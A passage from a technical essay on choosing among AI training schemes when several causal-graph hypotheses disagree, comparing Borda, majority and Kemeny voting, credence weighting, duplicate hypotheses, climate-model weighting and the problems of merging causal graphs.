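Applied to the 15 ballots at the start, this rules out A, because D beats A by 5 votes and D's largest loss is by 3. It also rules out B and C, because A beats each of them by 7 and A's largest loss is by 5. The rule must therefore pick D.

Then four more hypotheses become plausible, all with the ballot C, D, B, A. C now beats D by 7 and loses to no scheme by more than 5, so the rule can't pick D. B beats C by 5 and loses to no scheme by more than 3, so the rule can't pick C either. That leaves A and B, which the four new hypotheses both rank below D. If one of these hypotheses is true, adding support for them has made the result worse.

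After the same change, the Borda winner switches from A, which had 27 points, to D, which has 30. This is sensible because the new hypotheses rank A last and D second.

MacAskill and colleagues use almost the same ballots in an example about a military commander who is unsure which of five moral theories is right. They conclude that any rule that always picks the Condorcet winner is unsuitable for such decisions.

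That conclusion seems too strong for alignment schemes. The paradox can't occur if there is a Condorcet winner both before and after the new hypotheses arrive. If D beats B, extra ballots that rank D above B can't make B beat D, so B can't replace D as the Condorcet winner. Moulin also showed that some rules avoid the paradox when there are only three options, such as picking the scheme whose largest head-to-head loss is smallest and breaking ties in a fixed order. The objection is therefore serious mainly for a developer with at least four schemes whose majorities form a cycle.

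### The case for majority voting

When developers compare two schemes by majority, the result doesn't depend on which other schemes are on the list. If R beats every rival, a new scheme can stop R from being the Condorcet winner only by beating or tying it. Adding worse versions of M can't help M, no matter how many are added.

Kemeny's rule, which John Kemeny proposed in 1959, is a well-known way to handle cycles. It picks the ranking that disagrees least with the ballots, counting one disagreement for each pair of schemes that the ranking and a ballot put in opposite orders. In the five-hypothesis profile, the ranking R, M, Q has no disagreements with three of the ballots and two with each of the others, for a total of four. M, R, Q has five, M, Q, R has six, and the other three rankings have more than six, so Kemeny's rule picks R, M, Q. Whenever the strict majorities form a ranking, Kemeny's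 rule picks that ranking.

On the running example's cycle, Kemeny's rule doesn't settle the matter:

| Ranking | Disagreements with h₁ | With h₂ | With h₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, M, Q | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| M, Q, R | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Q, R, M | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| R, Q, M | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| M, R, Q | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Q, M, R | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Under Kemeny's rule, the three hypotheses' rankings tie for best. This eliminates the other three possible rankings, whereas the Borda count's three-way tie eliminates none. Any of the schemes could still be first under either method.

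Unequal weights break the tie. MacAskill and colleagues discuss a cycle in which one theory has a weight of 40% and the other two have 30% each. They argue that the theory with the most weight should win, because the three rankings are rotations of each other. Both rules give this result. But if h₁ has 40%, h₂ has 39% and h₃ has 21%, Kemeny's rule still puts R first, in line with the heaviest ballot, while the Borda count puts M first. Their principle therefore fits Kemeny's rule better than the Borda count, which they defend.

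In 1978 Young and Arthur Levenglick proved that Kemeny's rule is the only rule that treats all the options alike, respects majorities in a sense they made precise, and is consistent. They applied consistency to whole rankings rather than to winners, so their theorem does not contradict the example in which majority voting violated consistency. In that example, Kemeny's rule gives the group of three the ranking M, R, Q, and it gives the group of six a tie among R, M, Q; M, Q, R; and Q, R, M. The groups share a winner but no ranking, so consistency between rankings does not constrain the combined group's ranking.

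Kemeny's rule also guarantees, unlike the Borda count, that removing the last-ranked scheme won't change the order of the others. A scheme in last place adds the same number of disagreements however the others are arranged, so it doesn't affect which arrangement of them is best. In the five-hypothesis profile, Q comes last under both rules, but removing it changes the order of the other schemes only under the Borda count. Similarly, adding a scheme that ends up last under Kemeny's rule doesn't change the order of the schemes above it.

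This protection doesn't extend to every new scheme. In the earlier example with four schemes, S was a slightly worse version of R, and adding it moved R into first place under the Borda count. Adding S also breaks the tie under Kemeny's rule, but in favor of Q. Any ranking must go against at least one majority, because R, M and Q form a cycle. Going against the majority for M over Q adds one disagreement. Going against either of the other majorities now adds two, because each applies to S as well as R. The ranking with the fewest disagreements is therefore Q, R, S, M.

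### Are ranks a measure of anything?

The philosopher Christian Tarsney raised two objections to the Borda count in 2019. One is that a scheme loses one point for each step down a ballot, as if all the steps were the same size, although a ballot records only the order of the schemes.

MacAskill and colleagues partly agree. They recommend the Borda count only when theories rank the options without indicating how much better one is than another. Otherwise, they say, it discards information about the size of the differences. In their example, three options score 10, 9 and 0 under one theory and 0, 90 and 100 under another. The second option is nearly the best under both theories, but the Borda count places it exactly halfway between best and worst in each ranking.

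This restricts the Borda count to cases where nothing better is available, but it doesn't explain why equal steps between ranks are right in those cases. Causal graphs also don't fit that condition neatly, because the list of harmful incentives behind a ballot contains more information than the ballot, though less than a numerical scale would. A developer who has these lists has less need to guess magnitudes from ranks.

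Tarsney's other objection is that the result depends on how people divide up the options. If M comes in two equally safe versions, someone could list them as one scheme or two, and the Borda scores would change. MacAskill had proposed giving each option a size, with all the sizes adding up to 1. A scheme's score on a ballot is then the total size of the schemes below it minus the total size of those above it. Splitting M in two also splits its size, so the scores stay the same. Tarsney doubted that sizes could be assigned in any natural way without making the result depend on irrelevant details of the situation. In their 2020 book, MacAskill and colleagues still regard sizes as a satisfying solution.

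Sizes solve the problem when the two versions tie on every ballot, but they may not when one version is slightly worse. Suppose the five-hypothesis profile began with just R and M, each with a size of 1/2, and Q then split off from M. If M and Q each get 1/4, M's total score is 0.75 and R's is 0.5, so adding Q still changes the winner from R to M. R stays ahead only if Q gets less than 1/5. Anyone using this method therefore has to decide how large each scheme is, and it's hard to see what would make one answer correct.

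MacAskill and colleagues admit that removing an option from the list can change the Borda winner, and they are unsure how serious this is. Scoring each option against every conceivable option would avoid the problem, but nobody could do that calculation. They also argue that two common reasons for worrying about such changes are weak here. The first is that a person whose choices depend on the list might be led through a series of trades that leaves them worse off, but MacAskill and colleagues cite recent work disputing this. The second is tactical voting, which they dismiss because moral theories are not agents that could misreport their rankings.

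A person works out each causal graph's ballot, and other people decide which schemes go on the list, so the result can be manipulated even though a graph can't lie. As the example with worse versions of M shows, someone can change a Borda result by adding schemes to the list, without misreporting any ranking.

Another philosopher, Lee Elkin, pointed out in 2024 that voting methods also have trouble when a theory leaves options unranked, and argued that a version of the Borda count extended to handle such ballots fails. This matters for graphs because set inclusion often leaves schemes unranked. Suppose that under some hypothesis R has no harmful incentives, M has one on the overseer's preferences, and Q has one on the wider world. Set inclusion ranks R above the others but can't compare M with Q. If each scheme's score is the number of schemes below it minus the number above it, R gets 2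 and the others get −1, the same scores they would get if M and Q were tied.

If we add a scheme N that has M's harmful incentive and a second one on some third variable, N ranks below M, but N and Q are not comparable by set inclusion. M's score rises to 0 while Q's stays at −1. M now ranks above Q, although the hypothesis still gives no reason to think M is safer.

MacAskill and colleagues set incomplete rankings aside in the chapters where they defend the Borda count. Elkin recommends approval voting instead, in which voters approve as many options as they like and the option with the most approvals wins. This method handles unranked pairs, but someone has to decide what earns approval. In the five-hypothesis profile, if schemes earn approval only when they have no harmful incentives, R wins by three to two. If one harmful incentive is acceptable, M gets five approvals, R three and Q two.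 Approval voting therefore leaves the disagreement between R and M unresolved, because the winner depends on how many harmful incentives are acceptable.

### A compromise between the two rules

Nehring proposes a weighted Borda count, in which a scheme's score is the weighted average of its margins against its rivals. The ordinary Borda count weights every rival equally. Nehring suggests giving no weight to contests against an option that every voter ranks below some other option, because these contests let worse versions distort the result. In the five-hypothesis profile, this removes Q's influence, and R wins.

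One rule of this kind weights each rival by how many voters rank it first. Nehring calls it the pluri-Borda rule and shows that adding or removing such inferior options never changes its choice among the rest. The rule has a strange side effect, however. Suppose nine hypotheses give these ballots:

- Five rank the schemes R, M, Q.
- Two rank them M, Q, R.
- Two rank them Q, M, R.

R beats M by five to four, but the pluri-Borda rule picks M because M does much better than R against Q. Suppose new evidence then moves M above Q on the last two ballots. Every hypothesis now ranks M above Q, so contests against Q no longer count and R wins, even though the new evidence favored M.

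Nehring defends this by arguing that the change also affects how informative the comparisons with Q are. That may explain well how the rule works, but a developer would find it hard to justify rejecting M on the grounds that the evidence for its safety had improved.

### Evidence from benchmarks and elections

Research on AI benchmarks suggests that the Borda count's sensitivity to the list of candidates matters in practice. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) treated tasks as voters and AI models as candidates. Many benchmarks rank models by winning rate, how often a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task. This gives the same order as the Borda count.

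Their worked example happens to use the same three ballots as the running example. Four tasks rank three models in the order 1, 2, 3; three tasks rank them 2, 3, 1; and two rank them 3, 1, 2. Models 1 and 2 tie with 10 Borda points each. If a fourth model is added and ranks directly below model 2 on every task, model 2 gets 19 points and model 1 gets 16.

Zhang and Hardt then tested 11 benchmarks that use winning rates. On each, they first ranked only the top fifth of the models, then searched the remaining models for a set that would change that ranking the most when added. On more than half of the benchmarks, adding models moved at least one top model by at least half the greatest possible distance.

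The disturbance tended to be larger on benchmarks whose tasks gave more conflicting results for the models. The correlation was 0.61 when disturbance was measured by the share of pairs that switched order, and 0.50 when it was measured by the largest move. The correlations were stronger, at 0.96 and 0.77, on seven benchmarks that average numerical scores, where the disturbance came from random errors added to the tasks' answer labels rather than from extra models.

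These results show how much someone could change a ranking by carefully choosing which models to list, not how much it would change in ordinary use. They also concern winning rates and average scores, so they don't show that majority voting has the same problem. They do suggest that if a developer includes very different causal graphs to be thorough, a Borda ranking will depend more on which schemes are on the list.

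Sana and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion about the Borda count. They measured how badly a rule violates Arrow's conditions on a given set of ballots, rather than whether it ever violates them. One score starts at 1 and falls further the more the order of the remaining candidates changes when each candidate is removed in turn. The other is 1 if the result agrees with every majority, and falls as the result goes against larger majorities. On 1,070 Scottish local elections, the Borda count got the highest scores more often than any of the four other rules they tested.

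But none of those four rules was designed to pick the Condorcet winner. Three of them gave a point to each voter's top one, two or three candidates, and the fourth eliminated candidates in rounds. On the five-hypothesis profile, majority voting does better than the Borda count, scoring 1 on both formulas. The Borda count scores 2/3 on the first because one of the three possible removals reverses the order of the remaining pair. It also scores 2/3 on the second because it puts M above R, as only two of the five hypotheses do.

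Sana and colleagues also describe a procedure that discards the narrowest majorities until no cycle remains, then follows the remaining majorities. They prove that no rule can do better than this procedure on the second score. Their study therefore supports the Borda count over several common voting methods, but not over majority voting.

### Can another rule choose the rule?

Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) note in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* that several rules may satisfy whatever conditions people choose, which makes the choice among them somewhat arbitrary. They propose using the ballots to choose a rule. Their method randomly splits the voters into two groups, applies each candidate rule to both groups, and measures how much the two results differ. After many splits, it picks the rule with the smallest average difference. To exclude rules that ignore the ballots and always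 give the same ranking, they consider only rules that treat all voters alike and all options alike.

The idea is that a good rule would give similar results if someone repeated the process with similar voters. This makes sense for peer review, where a conference could have recruited different reviewers. It's less convincing for causal hypotheses, which are not a random sample from anything. Splitting five hypotheses would also leave one group with at most two members, so the results would depend heavily on how they were split.

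Choosing a rule for choosing rules runs into its own impossibility theorem. Berker and colleagues prove that no method that treats all voters alike can satisfy three conditions:

- If every ballot is upside down, the method picks the upside-down version of the rule it would otherwise have picked.
- If only the voters' first choices contain any information, and there are enough ballots, it picks the rule that counts first choices.
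- If two separate groups of voters lead it to pick some of the same rules, the combined group leads it to pick exactly those.

Their own method satisfies the first two conditions but not the third. They argue that the third matters less here, because a rule that suits two groups separately may not suit them together.

It helps if a developer chooses the voting rule before anyone knows the ballots. In the five-hypothesis profile, someone who knew the ballots could make either R or M win by choosing the rule. Berker and colleagues note that a formal procedure for choosing the rule makes it harder for a powerful person to change the rule for their own benefit.

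### How much of the choice is arbitrary?

Borda counting and majority voting both choose a scheme if more than (m − 1)/m of the hypotheses rank it first, where m is the number of schemes. This threshold is two-thirds with three schemes and 90% with ten, so agreement becomes harder to guarantee as the number of schemes grows.

When the rules disagree, the developer can consider what is likely to change. If people keep proposing new schemes, majority voting is safer, because adding worse versions of a scheme can't help that scheme unless there is a majority cycle. If the schemes are settled but the evidence about the graphs keeps changing, the Borda count has the advantage that more support for a graph never counts against the schemes it ranks highly. *Impartial Ordinalism* (Nehring, 2023) describes a similar trade-off between an unreliable Borda approach and a Condorcet approach that is more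 reliable but uses less information.

In the five-hypothesis profile, Borda counting and majority voting disagree because they give different weights to contests against Q. If the weights on contests against R, M and Q add up to 1, M wins when Q's weight is more than 1/5 and R wins when it is less, however the rest of the weight is divided. The ordinary Borda count gives Q a weight of 1/3, so M wins, while following the majority between R and M amounts to giving Q no weight, so R wins.

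Each method has a reason behind it. Q is worse than M whichever hypothesis is true, so comparisons with Q seem irrelevant, which supports majority voting. But Q ranks between M and R under two of the hypotheses, so R has at least two more harmful incentives than M under those hypotheses. That gap is relevant, which supports Borda counting. The ballots can't determine how much weight the gap deserves, so unless the developer can go back to the graphs, the choice between R and M is partly arbitrary, though Q loses whatever the weights.

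## What happens when some graphs are near copies of others?

In the five-hypothesis profile, R beats M by three votes to two. Suppose the three hypotheses that favor R all assume that the reviewers follow a fixed checklist, and differ only in what determines the reviewers' bonuses. The bonuses are constant in the first, depend on the markets in the second, and depend on the overseer's preferences in the third. Because of the checklist, the bonuses don't affect the ratings, so the differences between them change no incentives and the three ballots are identical.

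If a developer counts these three hypotheses as one, M beats R by two votes to one, and R drops from first place to last. If the two hypotheses that favor M also differ only in a harmless detail, and the developer merges them too, R and M tie. Duplicates also affect the Borda count, which picks M from the original profile. If the developer merges only the pair that favors M, R wins the Borda count by six points to five.

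Near copies are a problem when graphs vote, but not when people do. Two neighbors with identical opinions both have to live with the result, which is a good reason to give each of them a vote. A causal graph has nothing at stake, and a modeler can turn one into three by adding a detail. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) makes a similar point about benchmarks that treat tasks as voters. Tasks don't have to be treated equally, and adding many similar ones shouldn't change which AI model comes first.

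Agreement between graphs can still be evidence. If three teams worked separately and all concluded that the reviewers follow a checklist, their agreement is a reason to believe it. It would be hardly any reason if two of the teams had copied the first, even though there would still be three graphs.

### Weighting graphs by credence

The obvious remedy is to give each hypothesis h a weight w_h equal to its credence, the probability that people assign to it. The weights add up to 1. Write W(A, B) for the total weight of the hypotheses that rank A above B:

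W(A, B) = Σ w_h, summed over every h that ranks A above B.

Weighted majority voting puts A above B if W(A, B) > W(B, A).

Suppose the checklist hypothesis has a weight of 0.6 and the hypothesis that favors M has 0.4, so R beats M by 0.6 to 0.4. If a modeler splits the checklist hypothesis into three variants with 0.2 each, R still has 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6. The totals for every other pair also stay the same. The variants' weights can be added because they are probabilities and only one of the variants can be true.

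The formula doesn't show where the 0.6 came from, though. If a developer weights the list of five equally, the checklist hypothesis gets 0.6 in total and R wins. Equal weights on the merged list of three give it only a third and M wins, so weighting equally is not a neutral choice.

Data may not determine the weights either, because two graphs can fit the same observations, as in the earlier example about flattering reports. Until someone runs an experiment, the weights have to come partly from judgment.

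A small difference in judgment can greatly change the majority ranking. If the checklist hypothesis has a weight of 0.51, the ranking is R, M, Q. At 0.49 it is M, Q, R, so R drops from first to last over a difference that nobody could defend. A weighted Borda count changes more gradually, since M overtakes R when the weight falls below two-thirds and Q overtakes R only when it falls below one-third.

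A hypothesis with very little weight can also be decisive. If h₁ and h₂ from the running example have weight 0.49 each and h₃ has 0.02, the cycle remains, because no hypothesis has more than half of the weight. Moving 0.02 from h₂ to h₁ produces the ranking R, M, Q, while moving 0.02 from h₁ to h₂ instead produces M, Q, R.

### Is a graph with most of the weight a dictator?

Under weighted majority voting, a hypothesis with more than half of the weight decides every pair of schemes that it ranks strictly. The other hypotheses affect only the pairs that it ranks as tied. If the weights stay fixed while the ballots vary, that hypothesis is a dictator in Arrow's sense.

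Such power is hard to defend when the voters are people. *Weighted Electoral Control* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2013) mentions a system Sweden adopted in 1866 that gave the wealthiest members of rural communities as many as 5,000 votes. In a tenth of the districts, three voters could decide the result without regard for the interests of poorer voters.

Ignoring a hypothesis isn't unfair to it, because hypotheses have no interests. If h₁ has a probability of 0.6 and ranks R above M, then R is the safer of the two with a probability of at least 0.6. Letting the other hypotheses overrule h₁ would mean choosing M, which is probably less safe. That might be right if R would be much worse than M in the cases where M is safer, but the reason would then be the severity of the harms, which is a later topic.

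Splitting also shows that non-dictatorship is a poor test here. The checklist hypothesis is a dictator when it has a weight of 0.6. If a modeler splits it into three variants with weights of 0.2 each, no hypothesis is a dictator but the ranking is the same, so it makes little sense to object to the first list and accept the second.

A more serious worry is that the weight is wrong. People may be 60% confident in a graph because they haven't thought of the alternatives, and under majority voting that mistake lets the graph decide the whole ranking.

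### "One model, one vote" in climate science

Climate scientists have had a similar dispute for years. Research groups run the same experiments on their own climate models, and an international project collects the results. The usual summary gives every model equal weight, a practice known as "model democracy".

Knutti (2010), in *The end of model democracy?*, compared this to planning a garden party by checking the weather forecast in a second newspaper, which adds little because all the papers rely on the same few weather models. Research suggested that the collection of about 25 climate models then in use behaved like only five to ten independent ones. Several institutions had submitted two or three models that shared code. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019), in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, add that research groups share literature, ideas and the data they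 use to evaluate their models.

Knutti didn't think the problem had an easy solution. Forecasters can check a weather forecast the next day, but checking a climate projection may take decades. In most cases, how well a model matched the present climate was only weakly related to what it projected. Knutti also warned that giving less weight to unusual models could make scientists overconfident, since models may agree because they share the same errors.

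Seven years later, Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, argued that it was time to abandon strict model democracy. Equal weighting essentially assumes that the models are independent, that they are equally plausible, that they are scattered around the truth, and that their spread matches the real uncertainty. Strictly speaking, none of this holds. They proposed giving model i the weight

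w_i = exp(−D_i²/σ_D²) / (1 + Σ_{j≠i} exp(−S_ij²/σ_S²)),

rescaled so that all the weights add up to 1. D_i is the model's distance from observations, so the top of the fraction rewards accuracy. S_ij is its distance from model j, so the bottom counts how many times the collection roughly repeats the model. The constants σ_D and σ_S set how strict each part is. If two models are identical and have no other close relatives, the bottom is 2 for both, and each gets half of the weight that one would have had alone.

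A test of the new weights used climate models' projections of September Arctic sea ice. Some models simulated almost no ice in the present, while others simulated more ice in 2100 than is observed today. With the new weights, the models projected a nearly ice-free September by 2100 in a medium-emissions scenario, with a range of zero to about 4 million square kilometers. The unweighted range was too wide to support a conclusion.

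To choose σ_D, the researchers treated each model in turn as the truth and used the others to predict it. They wanted the true value to fall within the predicted 5–95% range about 90% of the time, which required a σ_D of at least 0.37. But duplicates affected this test of the method for handling them, because some of the "true" models had near copies among the predictors and were therefore easy to predict. With only one model per institution, the minimum σ_D rose to 0.57, which would make the ranges about 20% wider.

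Later studies show how much the weights can matter:

- Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*, applied a version of this formula to 129 runs of 33 models. Average warming by the end of the century in a high-emissions scenario fell from 4.1 °C to 3.7 °C, and the likely range narrowed by 13%. When older models stood in for the truth, weighting improved the predictions by about 17% on average.
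- Jiang, Shi and Raftery (2026), in *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models*, grouped 51 runs into 37 families and weighted each family by how well it matched recent temperatures. Their average estimate of the warming caused by each ton of carbon dioxide was higher than the one in the latest report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body.

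These results are compatible because Brunner and colleagues compared their result with equal weighting, whereas the IPCC had first excluded some models it judged extreme. The results also show that someone has to decide what counts as a duplicate. Jiang and colleagues grouped the runs by model name, so they counted the high-resolution and low-resolution versions of one German model as two families.

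Some people object to weighting models. A blog post, *reliability of ipcc ar4 cmip3 ensemble* (2010), defends "one member one vote" as a reasonable starting point because the truth seemed to lie toward the center of the models' spread. According to the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes' *how climate projections change with different model subsets*, choosing models that do well on one variable makes the estimates of other variables worse and the uncertainty ranges too narrow. Some researchers even reward similarity instead of penalizing it, giving more weight to models near the average because they take agreement as a sign of reliability.

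In *ClimateBench v2.0*, Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues (2026) write that model democracy persists despite growing evidence against it, and that there is still no consensus on how observations of the present climate should constrain projections in general.

### Can similarity replace credence?

Causal hypotheses about a system nobody has built have no track record, so the accuracy part of the climate formula is of little use for them. A developer could still use the similarity part to split weight among near copies.

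But copying a model can increase its share of the weight if another model is partly similar to it. Suppose models A and B are equally accurate, and similar enough that each adds 0.5 to the denominator of the other's weight. They then get equal weight. If someone adds an exact copy of A, A and its copy together get 62% of the three models' total weight, and B's share falls from 50% to 38%.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that some trouble of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose h₂ is very different from the three variants of the checklist hypothesis. It seems natural to give h₂ half the weight and split the other half among the variants. If the variants are equally far apart, each should get 1/6. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, the third should get 1/4 and the close pair 1/8 each. But all three variants can be almost identical in both cases, so near copies can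 get very different weights.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer still require near copies to get similar weights. They put fewer limits on how weight moves within a group, and require only that adding a copy has almost no effect on elements far from it.

Their method also needs the user to supply a measure of distance. Comparing the graphs' ballots would be a poor choice. One hypothesis might rank R first because reviewers follow a checklist, and another because reviewers never see anything the system can influence. Treating these hypotheses as copies would discard one of two different reasons for thinking R is safe. Counting the arrows on which two graphs differ avoids this problem, but gives a trivial arrow about bonuses the same weight as an important one. Using credences removes the need for a distance measure, but people still have to notice when two hypotheses are variants of one idea.

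### Who draws up the list?

Whoever draws up the list of graphs can change the result by adding or dropping some, even though the graphs themselves can't vote insincerely. In the five-hypothesis profile with equal votes, someone who wants M to win can add two variants of a graph that favors M, so that M beats R by four to three. M also wins if they instead drop two of the graphs that favor R.

Computer scientists call this control of an election. In 1992 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick asked how hard it is for a chair who knows every ballot to make a chosen candidate win, for instance by adding or deleting voters. In *Anyone but Him* (2005), Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe extended this work to a chair who only wants to stop a particular candidate from winning. A problem is "easy" here if a computer can always solve it reasonably quickly, and "hard" if no known method is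 quick in every large case. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists for the hard problems.

Control is easy under plurality voting, which counts only first choices. To help M, the chair adds ballots that rank M first or deletes ballots that rank its strongest rivals first. Making a scheme the Condorcet winner is hard, because a ballot that helps it against one rival may hurt it against another, but preventing it from winning is easy, because the chair needs only one rival that it can be made to lose to or tie with. *Controlling Borda Elections by Adding or Deleting either Votes or Candidates* (Zhou, Wang and Guo, 2024) reports the same pattern for the Borda count.

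| Rule | Making a scheme win, equal votes | Stopping a scheme, equal votes | Making a scheme win, weighted votes and three schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Condorcet winner | Hard | Easy | Hard |
| Borda count | Hard | Easy | Hard |

The last column comes from Faliszewski and colleagues. To see why weights make control harder, suppose the list has one hypothesis with the ballot R, M, Q and a weight of 20, and another with the ballot M, Q, R and a weight of 1. (The weights don't need to add up to 1.) The chair wants M to win and can add hypotheses that rank the schemes Q, M, R and whose weights are all even numbers. If the added weight is less than 20, R beats both rivals. If it is more than 20, Q does. M wins only if the chair finds hypotheses whose weights add up to exactly 20. When there are many hypotheses with large, irregular weights, finding such a combination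 is known to be hard.

None of this protects a developer with a short list of optional graphs. Twenty graphs allow only about a million combinations, and a computer can try them all. The search is even easier with equal votes and three schemes, because there are only six possible ballots without ties and the chair only has to decide how many of each to add.

Weighting graphs by credence protects better, at least against duplicates. A developer can require anyone who adds a graph to state where its weight comes from. A variant of an existing hypothesis takes part of that hypothesis's weight, so if it has the same ballot, adding it doesn't change the result. A new idea has to take weight from its rivals or from a share set aside for hypotheses that no one has thought of yet. That share also helps show how secure the result is. If R leads M by 0.48 to 0.42 and the other 0.10 is set aside, the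 missing hypotheses could still reverse the order.

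## Should the graphs be merged before the schemes are ranked?

So far, each hypothesis has supplied a ballot and a voting rule has combined the ballots. A developer could instead let the hypotheses vote on each arrow, merge the winning arrows into one graph, and rank the schemes on that graph alone. This is attractive because a single graph can't rank the schemes in a circle. But merging can give a different ranking from voting, and the merged graph may be one that nobody believes.

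### When each arrow wins but the path loses

Suppose three graphs differ about scheme M, which rewards the system for the overseer's approval, J. The system has a harmful incentive if a path runs from its decision, D, through the overseer's preferences, P, to J.

| Graph | D→P | P→J | Harmful path |
|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ | yes | yes | yes |
| g₂ | yes | no | no |
| g₃ | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

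Two of the three graphs contain no harmful path. But each of the path's two arrows is in two of the three graphs, so the merged graph has both arrows and therefore the path.

Merging the graphs first can reverse a ranking. Suppose scheme Q has a harmful incentive on the wider world, W, under all three graphs, and people think moving markets is less bad than manipulating the overseer. Q is then safer than M under g₁, while M is safer under g₂ and g₃. M wins the vote by two to one, but Q is safer on the merged graph.

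Philosophers call this pattern the discursive dilemma, and legal scholars noticed it in courts with several judges. Suppose a defendant is liable if and only if a contract was valid and the defendant did something it forbade. One of three judges accepts both claims, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. Two judges therefore think the defendant is not liable, although a majority accepts each claim. The court has to choose between voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion. With graphs, the arrows are the premises and the harmful incentives are the conclusion.

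Longer paths make the problem worse. Suppose the only possible harmful path to J is D→W→P→J, and each of three graphs lacks a different one of its arrows. M is then harmless under every graph, but each arrow still has two votes out of three, so the merged graph contains the path.

Requiring more votes for each arrow helps. If a path has k arrows and each is missing from fewer than 1/(2k) of the graphs, then fewer than half of the graphs lack at least one of them, so most graphs contain the whole path. A two-arrow path meets this condition when each arrow is in more than three quarters of the graphs, and a three-arrow path when each is in more than five sixths.

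Merging can also remove an effect that every graph includes. In *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014) describe a case in which everyone agrees that one variable affects another but not about what lies between them. For example, three teams might all think that the forecasts change the overseer's preferences, but one thinks this happens through colleagues, one through the news and one through the markets. Each route gets only one vote out of three, so the merged graph leaves out the incentive that all three teams warned about. Missing a real path is probably worse than including a false one, because it hides a danger, while a false path may lead the developer to reject a good scheme. Bradley and colleagues offer no rule for such cases.

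### Merging the running example

In the pension-fund example, three of the six disputed arrows (P→F, P→J and W→L) have two votes each, and the other three have one each. A majority merge therefore gives R and M a harmful incentive on P, and Q one on W. If the developer counts incentives, the majority cycle becomes a three-way tie. If the developer compares them by set inclusion, R ties with M, and Q can't be compared with either.

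This tie is more informative than the Borda count's, because Q comes first if an incentive on P is worse than one on W, and last if it is less bad. Adding up the harms under all three hypotheses gives the same answer, since across them R and M each have two incentives on P and one on W, while Q has one on P and two on W.

However, the merged graph matches none of the hypotheses. It differs from each of them on two arrows. Its contents also depend heavily on how many votes an arrow needs:

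| Votes an arrow needs | R's harmful incentives | M's | Q's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P and W | P and W | P and W |
| 2 | P | P | W |
| 3 | none | none | none |

So the same three hypotheses can make every scheme look as bad as possible or perfectly harmless.

Near copies also affect merging. In the five-hypothesis profile, three hypotheses share h₁'s arrows and two share h₂'s, so a majority merge reproduces h₁ and the ranking is R, M, Q. If the developer first counts the three near copies of h₁ as one, the merge reproduces h₂ and the ranking becomes M, Q, R.

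### Majorities can create a loop of causes

Bradley and colleagues found a further difficulty, which concerns the merged graph itself. In their example, an aid agency asks three experts what causes famine. All of them think that rainfall affects crop yields, but they disagree about the rest:

- Expert 1 thinks that crop yields affect famine, which affects political conflict.
- Expert 2 thinks that famine affects political conflict, which affects crop yields.
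- Expert 3 thinks that political conflict affects crop yields, which affect famine.

Each of these three arrows has two votes, so the majority graph runs from crop yields to famine to conflict and back to crop yields. A causal graph can't contain a loop, so the majority graph isn't a causal graph.

Averaging the experts' probabilities doesn't avoid such trouble. Suppose two experts agree that drought and political instability are independent. One gives each a probability of 20%, and the other gives each 80%. The average is 50% for each event. The experts' probabilities for both happening are 4% and 64%, which average 34%. If the events were independent, the averaged probability of both would have to be 25%. The averages therefore imply that drought and instability tend to occur together, which both experts deny. Bradley and colleagues recommend settling the graph first for this reason, and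 then combining the probabilities one variable at a time.

They then asked whether any rule could settle the graph while meeting four conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule handles every possible profile of graphs without loops.
- Acyclicity: the merged graph never has a loop.
- Unbiasedness: whether the merged graph has an arrow depends only on which graphs have that arrow, and the rule treats having it and lacking it alike.
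- Non-dictatorship: the merged graph doesn't always copy the same voter's graph.

They prove in Theorem 1 that no rule meets all four when there are three or more variables. They derive this from an earlier theorem by Dietrich and List about judgments that constrain each other logically, but a short argument shows the main idea.

A group of graphs is winning for an arrow if the merged graph has the arrow whenever exactly that group has it. By unbiasedness, for any group and any arrow, either the group or the remaining graphs are winning, but not both. Suppose group G is winning for U→V and group H is winning for V→X. Then the overlap of G and H must be winning for X→U. Otherwise the graphs outside the overlap would be winning for X→U, and there could be a profile in which exactly G has U→V, exactly H has V→X, and exactly the graphs outside the overlap have X→U. No graph in that profile would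 have all three arrows, but the merged graph would, so it would contain a loop. Winning groups can therefore be split into smaller ones until a single graph is left, much as decisive groups shrink in the proof of Arrow's theorem, and the voter who supplied that graph is a dictator.

### Ways around the theorem

Bradley and colleagues consider dropping each condition in turn. They don't recommend dropping acyclicity, and they think non-dictatorship is worth dropping only occasionally, when people trust one expert to draw the graph. The other two conditions are more promising candidates to drop.

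**A shared time order.** If everyone agrees on the order in which events happen, and that causes come strictly before their effects, no loop can form, however many or few votes an arrow needs. Causal influence diagrams often meet this condition because they have separate nodes for each time step, as in the cleaning robot's S₁ and S₂. Separate nodes would also help the aid agency. Crop yields this year could affect conflict next year, which could affect crop yields the year after, and the arrows would never turn back. (Modelers also have to agree on an order within each step, such as state, then action, then reward.)

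In the pension-fund example, the forecasts come first, then P and W, and then F, J and L, so merging can't produce a loop. But a time order doesn't prevent merging from producing a harmful path that most of the graphs lack. This happened with g₁, g₂ and g₃, even though all three follow the order D, P, J.

**Unidimensional alignment.** Suppose we can line up the hypotheses so that, for each arrow, all the hypotheses that include it are on one side of those that don't. This is like a single-crossing profile, with arrows in place of pairs of schemes. If the number of hypotheses is odd, the majority graph is the middle hypothesis's graph, so it has no loop and is at least one voter's graph.

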